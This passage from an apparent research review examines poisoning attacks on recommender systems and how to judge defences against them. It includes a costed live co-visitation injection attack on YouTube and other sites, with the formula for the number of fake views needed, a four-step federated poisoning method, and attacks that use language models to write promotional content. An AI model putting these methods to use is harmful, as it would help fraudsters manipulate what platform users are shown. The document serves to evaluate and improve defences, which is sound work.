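| VirusCascade (six tests) | Public pages, own lists | 5 per 100 users | None needed | Not reported, 19.9%, 38.4% (top 20 of 100) |
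| AGAS (small MovieLens) | All interactions | 0.5% to 3% of users across its tests | Up to 18 rounds | 0.18%, 1.36%, 4.00% (top 10) |

A white-box test usually measures how many fake accounts an attack needs and leaves out its other requirements, of which time may be the largest. AGAS needed about 24 minutes of computing to get its target into the top ten, but if a site retrained its recommender once a night, the attack's 18 rounds of feedback would take 18 days. KGAttack's 25 rounds would take 25 days if the recommender had to retrain on the same schedule. The photo attack needs no retraining, but if a shop processed new photos once an hour, 640 uploads would take almost four weeks. A seller who changed one product's photo that often would also be easy to notice.

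Waiting gives the operator more time to find the fake accounts. Suppose the operator detects and removes 2% of the remaining fake accounts each day. After 25 days, about 40% of the original accounts would be gone. If some of these were spy accounts, the attacker would lose feedback as well as influence. A white-box attacker could enter all its fake ratings shortly before the next retraining, leaving the operator less time to react before they took effect.

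Feedback is also noisier when the target is rarely recommended. In the small MovieLens test, the target's hit ratio before the attack was 0.18%. An attacker with 50 typical accounts would have a 91% chance of not seeing the target in any of their top ten lists. Even after the best rival attack had raised the hit ratio to 1.36%, that chance would still be 50%. A program that learns only from hits would struggle to tell whether a change had helped.

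AGAS partly avoids this problem because its director tracks the target's average rank, the share of actions the site accepts, and an estimate of how much the site reduces their weight. Researchers can supply these signals after every round of a simulation. But a real shop may show an account only a few dozen products, and it is unlikely to tell a suspicious account that its ratings no longer count.

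A live recommender also changes for reasons unrelated to the attack. Other customers keep buying things, new products arrive, and the operator may be testing two versions of the algorithm. If the publisher's novel rises after its latest fake ratings, the ratings may not be the cause. These simulations mostly hold everything else constant, so their feedback is probably more frequent and much cleaner than a real attacker's. Experiments on live platforms are a better guide to how well such attacks work in practice.

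The number of accounts needed on a large service is harder to judge. Five fake accounts among 100 users is 5%, which on a site with a million users would be 50,000 accounts. When Hao and colleagues raised the number of users from 100 to 500 but kept five fake accounts, VirusCascade was less effective but still outperformed one of its main rivals.

### Why success counts for more than failure

Like any successful attack, a successful black-box attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage. It also shows that the recommender is vulnerable to attackers who know very little about it. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because the defence may have worked or the attacker may have run out of accounts, queries or time.

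The number of fake accounts or steps an attack is allowed can easily decide the result. On one of the CD recommenders, VirusCascade reached 17.1% of users with three fake accounts per 100 real users and 37.4% with five. KGAttack usually beat its rivals on Last.FM only when it had more than 30 fake accounts to learn from. In the photo attacks, success kept rising with the number of steps, so a tester who stopped early would have underestimated the danger.

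The strength of these attacks also depends on which language model the attacker uses. In that CD test, VirusCascade reached 37.4% of users when GPT-4o wrote the product description, but only 15.1% when LLaMA-3 did. AGAS was about half as effective with a small language model as with Claude Opus 4.5. A defence that appears to withstand one of these attacks may therefore fail against the same attack with a better model.

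A successful attack should change a tester's mind more than a failed one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the tester thinks a defence is equally likely to be weak or strong. With a small query budget, the attack succeeds against 30% of weak defences and 2% of strong ones. A success raises the probability that the defence is weak from 50% to 94%, because 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02) ≈ 0.94. A failure lowers it from 50% to only 42%, because 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.98) ≈ 0.42.

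Now suppose a larger budget lets the attack succeed against 90% of weak defences. A failed attack then lowers the probability that the defence is weak to 9%. A black-box failure can be good evidence of a strong defence, but only if the tester has reason to believe that the attack would have beaten a weak one. One way to check is to run the attack first, with the same budget, against a recommender with no defence.

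Successful attacks need checking too, because they show less when the attacker had more advantages. AGAS had access to every genuine interaction, so its results don't show what an outsider could do with recommendations alone. KGAttack had less information, but it was tested on a ranking that was much easier to climb. Crude fake accounts are a useful comparison. If they do nearly as much damage, as they did on the book data, the recommender is weak even against attackers who learn nothing.

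Testers can make failures more informative by reporting how the damage grows with the number of accounts, queries and rounds, and by running a white-box attack with the same limits on what the attacker can change. In the clothing test, the photo attack with access to the top 1% of the ranking succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 91% for the white-box attack against the same recommender.

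## Which attackers are realistic

A white-box attacker can do far more damage than an outsider, but an operator may doubt that any such attacker exists. Roy, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems*, argue that white-box and grey-box attacks are "unrealistic for real-world applications" because security and privacy features make it hard for attackers to learn enough about the system. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, agree that attackers can rarely get complete knowledge, and they don't consider white-box attacks a severe threat. They still include these attacks because researchers can use them to "analyze the robustness of the target system in the worst case".

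In their surveys' discussions of white-box attacks, Roy and colleagues judge who is likely to attack, which matters to an operator with a limited security budget, while Zhao and colleagues ask how much damage is possible.

The surveys disagree about grey-box attackers. Roy and colleagues include anyone who knows the general type of algorithm or has a subset of the training data. Zhao and colleagues think such attackers are more practical and dangerous than white-box ones, since anyone can collect ratings and reviews from Amazon, train a surrogate model on them and plan an attack. Experiments on live websites support Zhao and colleagues' view.

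### Attacks on live websites

In 2017, Yang and Gong reported in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* that they had manipulated recommendations on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They targeted lists such as "people who viewed this also viewed". A recommender of this kind counts how often people view two items together, and then adjusts for how popular each item is. Google had published YouTube's method, in which the similarity of items i and j can be

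s_ij = w_ij / (w_i × w_j)

where w_ij is the number of joint views and w_i and w_j are each item's total views. Amazon had published its method too. Yang and Gong therefore knew the general type of algorithm on both sites without breaking in, which makes their attack grey-box by Roy and colleagues' definition.

The attack uses a script that opens the target item and a chosen "anchor" item one after the other, many times, until the target appears in the anchor's list. Suppose the script adds m joint views of target t and anchor j. The target overtakes item k, the last one in the anchor's list, when

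(w_jt + m) / (w_t + m) > w_jk / w_k

The anchor's views appear on both sides and cancel. In an invented example, the target has 1,000 views, none shared with the anchor. Item k has 2,000 views, 100 of them shared with the anchor, so the right-hand side is 0.05. The attacker needs 53 fake joint views.

What the attacker knows determines how easily it can find that number. An insider with access to the database could calculate it directly. An outsider on YouTube can see the view counts but not the joint views, so it has to work from an upper limit, add fake views gradually and stop when the target appears. On eBay, the outsider can't see the view counts either, so it has to estimate them from reviews and purchases and correct the estimates as the attack goes on.

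Yang and Gong distinguish attackers with high, medium and low knowledge. They tested the high-knowledge attacker only in a simulation with 100,000 items, where each attacker could make 5,000 fake joint views. The low-knowledge attacker achieved almost a third of the high-knowledge attacker's effect.

The live tests used one computer and a service costing about $10 a month that let it connect from more than 100 addresses. The attack ran for three weeks, after a week spent estimating missing figures. On YouTube, it added about 2,400 fake joint views every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 in all. On average, each of the 20 promoted videos appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos. Those other videos had more than 600,000 past views between them, though that figure doesn't measure how many people saw the promoted videos.

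The low-knowledge attacks also worked. Promoted restaurants on Yelp got into the lists of more than 20 others on average, and promoted LinkedIn profiles got into about 15 more lists. On eBay, a smaller share of the chosen anchors worked than on YouTube. Yang and Gong attribute this to the hidden view counts, but eBay also gave more weight to registered users and had five places per list, compared with YouTube's nine, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. Their simulation is better evidence of that effect. When it showed view counts only in ranges of 2,000, the medium-knowledge attack lost about 40% of its effect.

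These results are old, and the sites have changed since. Even in 2017, Yang and Gong didn't know whether the attack would work on the deep-learning recommender YouTube had recently introduced.

*Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an outsider could copy a live recommender. The researchers followed recommendations from item to item on Amazon, Airbnb and NetEase Music, and rated films on MovieLens to see what it would suggest. At their limit of four requests a minute, collecting 50,000 Amazon products would take just under nine days if each needed one request. Their surrogate model reproduced 95% to 97% of the recommendations for Airbnb listings in Manhattan. It reproduced 50% to 75% for Amazon products in general, of which they had sampled only 0.014%.

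These figures may overstate the surrogate's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues drew the test items from the same samples they had collected for training, so the attacker had already seen many of the right answers. In Manhattan, they tested all 5,000 listings in the sample.

For ethical reasons, the attack itself was run only on stored datasets. Against an item-based recommender trained on MovieLens ratings, fake accounts equal to 1% of users gave the targets an HR@10 of 11.72%, compared with 2.33% for a random attack. The attacker's knowledge in this study is realistic, since it comes from ordinary use of a site. It is more doubtful whether an attacker could create enough fake accounts, because 1% of a large site's users is a great many.

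### What fraud cases leave out

Known cases of real fraud are hard to interpret, though they ought to be the best guide to what attackers know. In 2002, Amazon found that users had manipulated its recommendations, but we can't infer from that alone how much they understood about the recommender.

Records also include only the attacks that someone noticed. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020) observe in *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics* that the vast majority of detection methods assume certain properties of an attack in advance. Such methods are most likely to find attacks that resemble earlier ones. For example, if a site suffered 90 crude attacks and 10 well-informed ones, and its detector caught 80% of the crude attacks and 10% of the well-informed ones, its records would contain 72 crude attacks and one well-informed attack. Well-informed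 attacks would make up about 1% of recorded attacks but 10% of all attacks.

Many fraudsters may have no need for more knowledge of the system, so the absence of informed attackers from the records isn't evidence that they exist. On the sparse video data that Fang and colleagues used, random fake accounts reached 58% of users, and a seller who could do that would have no reason to bribe an engineer. That could change once the operator installed a defence that stopped crude attacks. Attackers' current knowledge is therefore an uncertain guide to what they would learn if they had to.

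### Ranking code that anyone can read

Some companies publish information that an attacker would otherwise have to steal or guess. Twitter, now called X, released code for its recommender in March 2023. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that the release did not include the data, and that key parameters, lists of input features and model weights were missing or described only in general terms. Some of the scoring weights became known anyway through a leaked file. According to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, the file gave a post about −369 points for a report and +75 for a reply that the post's author engaged with.

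X published code for a new system in January 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reported that Elon Musk had promised to update it every four weeks. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers thought the release did little to help anyone understand how X works. In July, Musk promised to publish the company's entire codebase after a security review, as TechNews reported in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

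The next release, on August 13, was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. It included the filters and the weights that X gives to different signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. ETV Bharat reported in *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) that outside researchers had trained and run X's scoring model, Phoenix, on their own before the release. An attacker with suitable data could presumably do the same and get a surrogate model of the same type as Phoenix.

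X kept private the systems that use Grok, an AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers couldn't learn how to get round them. A realistic attacker on X may therefore know the ranking algorithm in detail but not an important part of the defence.

Explanations of the code are also reaching people who would never read it themselves. Two weeks after the August release, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained to musicians and marketers how X treats video, replies and links. Most of those readers presumably want to promote their work honestly, but a fraudster can read the same advice.

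X launched another tool in August that could help attackers more directly. According to Business Standard, a page called Under the Hood shows users whether X has labelled their account or posts in ways that could limit their reach. The pilot is open to randomly selected accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the past month. An attacker with access could see which of its fake accounts X had labelled and stop using them. In the AGAS simulations, the attacker had to estimate how much the site was reducing its accounts' influence.

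Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and explain their relative importance in plain language. The article doesn't require them to publish code, trained parameters or users' data. A fraudster could therefore learn which signals are worth faking but not exactly how much each one counts.

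### Recommenders that share their parameters

Federated recommenders share part of the model with participants by design. In the type that *Spattack* targets, participants receive all the item embeddings and the model's other shared parameters in every round of training. Their devices send back proposed changes, which the server combines, but keep the users' own embeddings private.

An attacker who joins as an ordinary participant therefore always has the current item embeddings but has to guess other people's. The Spattack method does this in four steps:

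1. Choose a few items that the intended audience uses. To reach older people, for example, the attacker might choose medications and walking canes.
2. Calculate an embedding for an imaginary user who chose those items, and another for a user who chose unrelated ones.
3. Work out changes to the model that would raise the target's score for the first user and lower it for the second.
4. Send those changes to the server as if they came from normal training.

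The attacker controlled 0.1% of participants on MovieLens-1M, or about six people, and 0.2% on two smaller datasets. On all three, the target reached the top five recommendations of everyone in the intended audience and 4% to 6% of other users. However, the percentages for the small MovieLens dataset are consistent with an intended audience of only seven people. The attack was also less selective in longer lists. On Steam, a video game dataset, the target appeared in the top ten for 58% of users outside the intended audience.

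One defence takes the median of the participants' proposed changes instead of their average. This stopped the attack completely on both MovieLens datasets but made recommendations noticeably less accurate. It also failed when the attacker controlled 1% or more of participants.

The Spattack attacker has realistic knowledge for a federated system, but it can send the server any changes it likes, whereas a fake account on an ordinary site can only add ratings or clicks. Six malicious participants in this experiment may therefore be much more powerful than six fake accounts on an ordinary site.

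### Why black-box tests can be unrealistic too

Black-box experiments usually limit what the attacker knows but make almost everything else easy. Most use public datasets, retrain the recommender whenever the attack requires it, and leave out the fraud checks that real sites use. When Yang and Gong attacked live sites, they had to wait 24 to 48 hours for fake views to change the recommendations. They also met complications that simulations tend to lack. Amazon replaced its "also viewed" list with one based on purchases once an item had sold more than about five times in a certain period. On Yelp, some recommended businesses kept their places despite the attacks, perhaps because they had paid for them.

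*IndirectAD* addresses a common weakness of these experiments, the large number of fake accounts. Many attacks need fake accounts equal to at least 1% of users, but *IndirectAD* tests its attack with 0.05%. On a site with a million users, that would be 500 accounts instead of 10,000. On Amazon book data, the attack raised the target's HR@20 in the intended audience from zero to 0.381%, while the attack by Tang and colleagues left it at zero.

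In the experiment, however, 0.05% of users meant five fake accounts, and on MovieLens-1M it meant one. All the hit ratios in the main book test are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests an audience of 1,050 people. If so, a hit ratio of 0.381% was four people. The audience also had similar tastes, which made it easier to reach. With a randomly chosen audience, the hit ratio was 0.0117% in one test and 0.1857% in another. Such small numbers make it hard to predict what 500 accounts would do on a site with a million users.

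The attacker in *IndirectAD* is described as black-box but uses half of the dataset to plan the attack. That may be realistic for a site that publishes its reviews, but probably not for one whose recommender learns mainly from private purchases. *IndirectAD* also acknowledges that the attack has not been tested against the anti-abuse systems of working platforms, which can include bot detection, checks on the timing of activity, and searches for connected groups of fake accounts.

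The table separates what each attacker knew from what it could do.

| Study | Knowledge | Source of the knowledge | Capability | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Gong (YouTube) | General algorithm, recommendation lists, view counts | Publications and public pages | About 100,000 fake joint views in three weeks | Yes |
| *Reverse Attack* | Recommendation lists | Ordinary use of the site | Fake accounts equal to 0.1% to 5% of users | Copying only |
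| *Spattack* | Item embeddings, shared parameters | Sent to every participant | 0.1% to 0.2% of participants, who can send any changes | No |
| *IndirectAD* | Half of the dataset | Public data, by assumption | Fake accounts equal to 0.05% or 0.1% of users | No |

Critics doubt that a real attacker would know as much as a white-box test assumes, but a test can be just as unrealistic about what the attacker can do. Yang and Gong left "people also purchased" lists out of their live tests because an attacker would have had to buy the products, and knowing the algorithm would not have lowered that cost. A white-box test with a realistic budget may therefore be closer to a real attack than a black-box test that gives the attacker thousands of free accounts.

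Fraud detection makes capability harder to estimate, because what an attacker knows affects how many of its accounts survive. Suppose the publisher in the invented example registers 100 accounts and the bookshop removes 80 before training. A simulation without fraud detection would give the publisher five times as many working accounts as it has. But if the publisher learned which behaviour exposed the accounts, it might keep 60 instead of 20. A tester can include this effect by limiting how many accounts the attacker registers and running the site's detector as part of the test.

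## How the assumed attacker changes the verdict on a defence

An operator choosing between two defences wants the one that would lose less to the attackers it will actually face. Test results can be a poor guide, because a defence that does well against one assumed attacker may do nothing against another, so the ranking of two defences can reverse. Researchers have tested adversarial training of embeddings, for example, against direct changes to the embeddings and against fake accounts, both with and without giving the attacker full knowledge, and the verdicts differ widely.

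### Training against the most harmful small change

He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, introduced the standard method, adversarial personalised ranking (APR). It builds on a kind of matrix factorisation that learns from pairs of items, one that the user chose and one that the user didn't. For user u, chosen item i and other item j, the training loss is

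−ln σ(score(u, i) − score(u, j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The loss is small when the chosen item has a comfortable lead. APR first trains the model in the ordinary way and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a user and a pair of items.
2. Use the gradient to find the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Shift the embeddings a distance ε in that direction.
4. Adjust the original embeddings to reduce the loss both with and without the shift.

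In the explanation of matrix factorisation, the invented user has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), and the two films have (1.0, 0.5) and (0.2, 1.0). The first film, which the user chose, leads by 0.67. If ε is 0.5 and only the user's embedding moves, the most harmful shift takes it to about (0.48, 0.37) and cuts the lead to 0.20. A shift of the same length at right angles to that one would leave the lead unchanged. When embeddings have dozens of numbers, nearly all random shifts are almost at right angles to the harmful one, so random noise does little damage. On Gowalla, He and colleagues found that random shifts with ε at 0.4 lowered nDCG@100 by 1.6%, while harmful shifts of the same size lowered it by 21.2%.

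"Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation" changes the embeddings because a recommender's inputs are mostly identity numbers. An image with slightly altered pixels still shows the same thing, but replacing user 17 with user 18 means a different person. The paper treats the model's sensitivity to small shifts as a sign that it had overfitted its training data. The main aim of APR was to make recommendations more accurate, rather than to stop fraud, and it improved accuracy by 11.2% on average.

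### A longer search for harmful changes

APR finds its harmful shift in a single step, which is quick but approximate. In *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) tested APR against shifts built up in many small steps, with the gradient recalculated after each one. The results were almost the same whether the steps started from the model's own embeddings or from a random point nearby.

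The table shows accuracy, measured by nDCG@10, on Last.fm music data and MovieLens-1M. The multi-step figures are averages over different numbers of steps, and each range covers the two versions.

| Data and model | No shift | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm, ordinary training | 0.2033 | 0.1216 | 0.0100–0.0111 |
| Last.fm, APR | 0.2421 | 0.2147 | 0.1010–0.1030 |
| MovieLens-1M, ordinary training | 0.0447 | 0.0368 | 0.0172–0.0174 |
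| MovieLens-1M, APR | 0.0462 | 0.0419 | 0.0228–0.0231 |

On Last.fm, the model with APR lost 11% of its accuracy under the one-step shift it was trained against and about 58% under multi-step shifts. APR still helped a great deal, since the ordinary model lost about 95% and after 25 steps was recommending little better than at random. A tester who used only the one-step shift would have put the defended model's loss at about a fifth of what a longer search found, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model in both tests.

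The difference may be partly due to the multi-step attacker being able to make larger changes, as well as its longer search. ε was 0.5 in both kinds of test, but in the one-step test it was the total length of the shift, while in the multi-step tests it was the most that any single number in an embedding could change. Each step in the multi-step tests had a length of ε/4, so according to the published formulas, 25 steps in roughly the same direction could move an embedding by about 3.1, six times as far as the single step.

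The same problem affects another of the paper's results. Anelli and colleagues report that multi-step shifts with ε at 0.1 did as much damage as one-step shifts with ε at 0.5, which they describe as a fifth of the budget. But 25 steps of 0.025 can add up to 0.625, so the multi-step shifts may have been about as long as the one-step shifts. This doesn't affect the comparison between APR and ordinary training, because both models were tested with the same multi-step shifts.

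APR made recommendations more accurate on average but concentrated them on fewer items, which little-known musicians might consider harmful. Without any attack, the ordinary Last.fm model recommended 6,220 different items across all its users' top-ten lists, while the model with APR recommended 3,847. On MovieLens-1M, the number fell from 2,247 to 1,486.

### Do embedding tests predict resistance to fake accounts?

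Anelli and colleagues want to know whether training leaves a model so fragile that a small variation in its embeddings could ruin its recommendations. They write that they do not have in mind an attacker who edits the embeddings. They mention that embeddings also change in ordinary use, for example when the model is updated to include new users or products.

Fake accounts are new users too, so a model that withstands all changes up to ε could plausibly withstand them as well. It would if every change the accounts could cause were smaller than ε, but some are much larger. In the earlier invented example of two sites, the same 15 fake ratings raised a book's number by 2.25 where it had 5 genuine ratings and by only 0.09 where it had 500. A test of all changes up to 0.5 would cover the second site but not the first, and sellers are most likely to want to promote items with few ratings.

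The two kinds of test also measure different damage. Anelli and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy for all users, but a seller wants one item to appear in more recommendation lists. That can happen with little loss of accuracy, as it did in Lam and Riedl's tests. An embedding test is too severe in other respects, because it moves all the embeddings in harmful directions at once, which a few fake accounts probably couldn't do.

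*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) argues mathematically that adversarial training can protect a recommender against fake users. It analyses a toy recommender with a single item that each user likes or dislikes. The attacker adds fake users and can give them any embeddings within a limit. After some ordinary training, one more round of adversarial training makes a wrong prediction for a genuine user less likely than one more round of ordinary training does, as long as the perturbation isn't too large.

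Some of that advantage comes simply from faster training. Let u be the user's embedding, v the item's embedding, r the user's rating (+1 or −1) and η the size of a training step. An ordinary round adds ηrv to u. An adversarial round gives

u_new = (1 − ηλε / ‖u‖) u + (1 + λ) ηrv

where λ is the weight on the adversarial part of the loss and ‖u‖ is the length of u. If ε is almost zero, this is ordinary training with steps that are 1 + λ times as large, and the theorem still holds. The theorem therefore can't show that the perturbation itself protects anyone. Further theorems do give it a role, because their bounds on the improvement rise with ε until the first bracket reaches zero. The theorems also concern wrong predictions in general, not the promotion of a chosen item, and they cover only the toy recommender.

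### Two methods from 2024

The first bracket reaches zero later for users with long embeddings, so in theory those users can benefit from larger perturbations. The same paper turns this into a method called PamaCF. It sets each user's perturbation to

ε_u = ρ σ((‖u‖ − m) / m)

where m is the average length of the users' embeddings and ρ is a maximum that the operator chooses. A user of average length gets half of ρ, and one with twice the average length gets 73% of it.

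*Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang and colleagues) proposes vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), which is meant to give larger perturbations to users whom the model fits closely, meaning those with low loss. The printed formula seems to do the opposite. If losses are positive, a user with half the average loss gets 12% of the maximum perturbation, while one with 1.5 times the average loss gets 88%. It is worth checking the code before repeating the experiment.

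The same team tested both methods in much the same way. The attacker added fake accounts equal to 1% of the number of users to promote five target items that nobody was being recommended. The tests were black-box because the attacker didn't know the recommender's architecture or parameters. For a recommender that used matrix factorisation, the table gives the percentage of users with a given target in their top 50, averaged over the targets. MIND is a dataset of news readers.

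| Data and attack | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.064 |
| Gowalla, DL | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Gowalla, Tang and colleagues | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Yelp, random | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Yelp, bandwagon | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Yelp, DL | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
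| Yelp, Tang and colleagues | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| MIND, random | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| MIND, bandwagon | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| MIND, DL | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

APR had reduced the damage in every embedding test, but its results here are mixed. On Gowalla it stopped most of the damage from the DL attack, while the other three attacks did slightly better with APR than without it. Those increases may be noise, but the random attack's rise on MIND, from 0.032% to 0.083%, is too large to be noise. APR did better with a graph-based recommender, lowering the targets' hit ratio in ten of eleven tests and leaving it unchanged in the other. Over both types of recommender, it helped in 17 of 22 tests.

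Embedding robustness therefore seems to be a useful but unreliable predictor of resistance to fake accounts. Some more direct evidence for the connection comes from VAT and PamaCF, where increasing the perturbation generally improved resistance to fake accounts, although VAT's improvement levelled off at a maximum of about 0.6. None of these studies ran both kinds of test on the same set of models, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

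VAT and PamaCF reduced the damage in all eleven tests, and neither seems to reduce accuracy. On clean Gowalla data, HR@20 rose from 11.35% without a defence to 13.06% with APR and 13.48% with PamaCF, and VAT scored about the same as PamaCF. HR@20 doesn't measure whether the recommendations also narrowed to fewer items, as they did with APR on Last.fm.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an adaptive version of the DL attack against VAT on Gowalla. It reached 0.033% of users, slightly more than the 0.028% reached by the ordinary version, though the difference is small enough to be chance. They nevertheless describe VAT as doing better against the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack is probably weak, because the random attack, which uses no knowledge of VAT or of the model, reached 0.121% of users, nearly four times as many. Zhang and colleagues could not adapt the attack by Tang and colleagues,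 because it depends too closely on the victim's loss function.

### When the ranking of defences reverses

*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (Xu, Wu and Lian, 2023) tested APR and three other defences under a different threat model. The attacker knows all the data and the model's structure and parameters, and adds fake accounts equal to about 3% of users. The threat model doesn't specify whether the attacker knows about the defence.

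Two of the other defences change how matrix factorisation learns. LTSMF ignores the ratings that the model fits worst, and RMF uses a training objective that reduces the influence of unusual ratings. The third, real-time vicinal defence (RVD), is Xu and colleagues' own. Before making recommendations for a user, it finds the users with the most similar embeddings and briefly trains the model on their data alone. It restores the original model after making the recommendations. The idea is that few of a user's nearest neighbours will be fake.

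The table shows the targets' HR@50 on MovieLens-1M, which was zero before the attacks. MixInf selects its fake accounts by their estimated influence, and MixRand omits that step. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Attack | No defence | APR | LTSMF | RMF | RVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUSH | 0.999 | 0.596 | 0.400 | 0.064 | 0.011 |
| PGA | 0.928 | 0.453 | 0.197 | 0.214 | 0.004 |
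| TNA | 0.998 | 0.462 | 0.799 | 0.166 | 0.002 |
| MixInf | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.200 | 0.027 | 0.564 |
| MixRand | 1.000 | 0.773 | 1.000 | 0.075 | 0.042 |
| Random | 0.976 | 0.029 | 0.671 | 0.212 | 0.004 |
| Average | 0.998 | 0.501 | 0.599 | 0.199 | 0.001 |
| Mean of the seven | 0.986 | 0.544 | 0.552 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Highest of the seven | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 | 0.564 |

A tester who ran only MixInf would rank LTSMF far above APR, but one who ran only MixRand would rank APR higher. Both attackers had the same declared knowledge and number of accounts, so the choice of attack alone reverses the order.

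The ranking of RVD and RMF also depends on how the tester combines the results. Six of the seven attacks did less damage against RVD than against RMF, and the mean damage was lower too. Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that RVD does best in most cases. But MixInf got the targets into the top-50 lists of 56% of users despite RVD, while no attack reached more than 21% against RMF. A tester who wants to limit the worst damage found would therefore choose RMF. On Yelp data, RVD had both the lower mean and the lower maximum.

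APR's results depended heavily on the dataset. On Yelp, six of the seven attacks were more effective against APR than against no defence. In the most extreme case, APR raised the average attack's hit ratio in the top 500 from 0.163 to 0.978. In the black-box tests by Zhang and colleagues, APR instead reduced the damage from all four attacks on Yelp. The attacker's greater knowledge can't be the main reason for this difference, since the average attack needs only each item's average rating. The two studies also differed in their versions of the Yelp data, numbers of fake accounts and list lengths, so their results don't show which of these mattered.

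A stronger attack can also reverse a close ranking. When Xie and colleagues tested PamaCF in 2026, the 2021 method of training on fake users did better than PamaCF against a standard attack but worse once the attacker added SharpAP. The gap was fewer than five users in both tests.

### Choosing by expected loss

The mean in the last table would be the operator's expected loss if fraudsters used all seven attacks equally often, but they won't. To find the defence with the lowest expected loss, an operator has to estimate how likely each kind of attacker is, and that defence can differ from the one that does best in worst-case testing.

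Suppose, in an invented example, that an operator can install only one of two defences. Damage is in arbitrary units.

| | Informed attacker | Uninformed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 10 | 6 |
| Defence B | 40 | 1 |

A tester who looks only at the worst case will choose A, because 10 is less than 40. Now let p be the probability that an attacker is informed. The expected damage from an attack is

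A: 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

B: 40p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 39p

B has the lower expected damage when

1 + 39p < 6 + 4p

35p < 5

p < 1/7

Expected damage is lower with B if fewer than one attacker in seven is informed. If 5% of attackers are informed, it is 6.2 with A and 2.95 with B. If 20% are, it is 6.8 with A and 8.8 with B. The threshold is low because, compared with A, B reduces damage by only 5 units against an uninformed attacker but increases it by 30 against an informed one.

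The accuracy lost to a defence can move the threshold a long way. Suppose an attack happens in one month out of ten, and A makes recommendations worse by one unit every month while B does not. A's expected monthly loss is then 1 + 0.1(6 + 4p), and B's is 0.1(1 + 39p). B is now the better choice until p reaches 3/7.

The calculation is easy once the operator knows p, but p is very hard to estimate. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* states that real attackers usually have limited knowledge, because recommender systems are complex, change often and protect their data. That is plausible, but "usually" could mean 80% of attackers or 99%, and those figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Counting known frauds may not help much, since detectors can miss well-informed attackers more often than crude ones.

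The probability p also depends on which defence the operator installs. If an attacker's profit equals the damage done, learning about the system is worth 4 units to someone attacking A and 39 units to someone attacking B. An attacker who could bribe an insider for the equivalent of 20 units would do so only if the site used B. In the extreme case, every attacker of A would stay uninformed and do 6 units of damage, while every attacker of B would become informed and do 40. An operator who estimated p from past attacks on A, and then switched to B because p was low, could therefore suffer much more damage than before.

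The damage figures are uncertain too. The 40 would come from the best attack testers had found, so the true worst case could be higher. If it were 70, the threshold would fall from 1/7 to 1/13. The average is also the wrong thing to minimise if the operator could not survive one very damaging attack.

Despite these problems, the calculation is useful even without a good estimate of p. An operator who thinks p is between 1% and 5% can choose B under this model. If the operator thinks p is between 5% and 30%, the choice depends on where in that range p falls, which nobody has established. The operator may then prefer A because its damage varies less.

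### What a tester should disclose

To repeat such a calculation or check a claim about a defence, a reader needs to know exactly which attacker the tester simulated. A tester should state separately whether the attacker has the interaction data (and what share of it), the algorithm, the trained parameters, the returned recommendations, the item content and details of the defence. Xu and colleagues specify the data, structure and parameters, but a reader can't tell whether their attacker knows about RVD. An attacker who knows about RVD might try to surround chosen users with fake neighbours.

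The tester should also describe the attacker's capability in enough detail to show which attacks the defence was tested against, including the number of accounts, the ratings per account, the number of attempts and the parts of the system the attacker can change. *VENOMREC* (2026) describes an attack that promotes products by altering their content. A filter that checks users' histories had almost no effect on it, lowering a measure of the promoted products' exposure in top-20 lists from 0.7317 to 0.7280 in one setting and raising it slightly in another. The filter never examines the altered content, so its success against fake histories would not support a general claim of robustness. Two filters that do check text also failed to stop the attack, although one lowered the measure to 0.6357.

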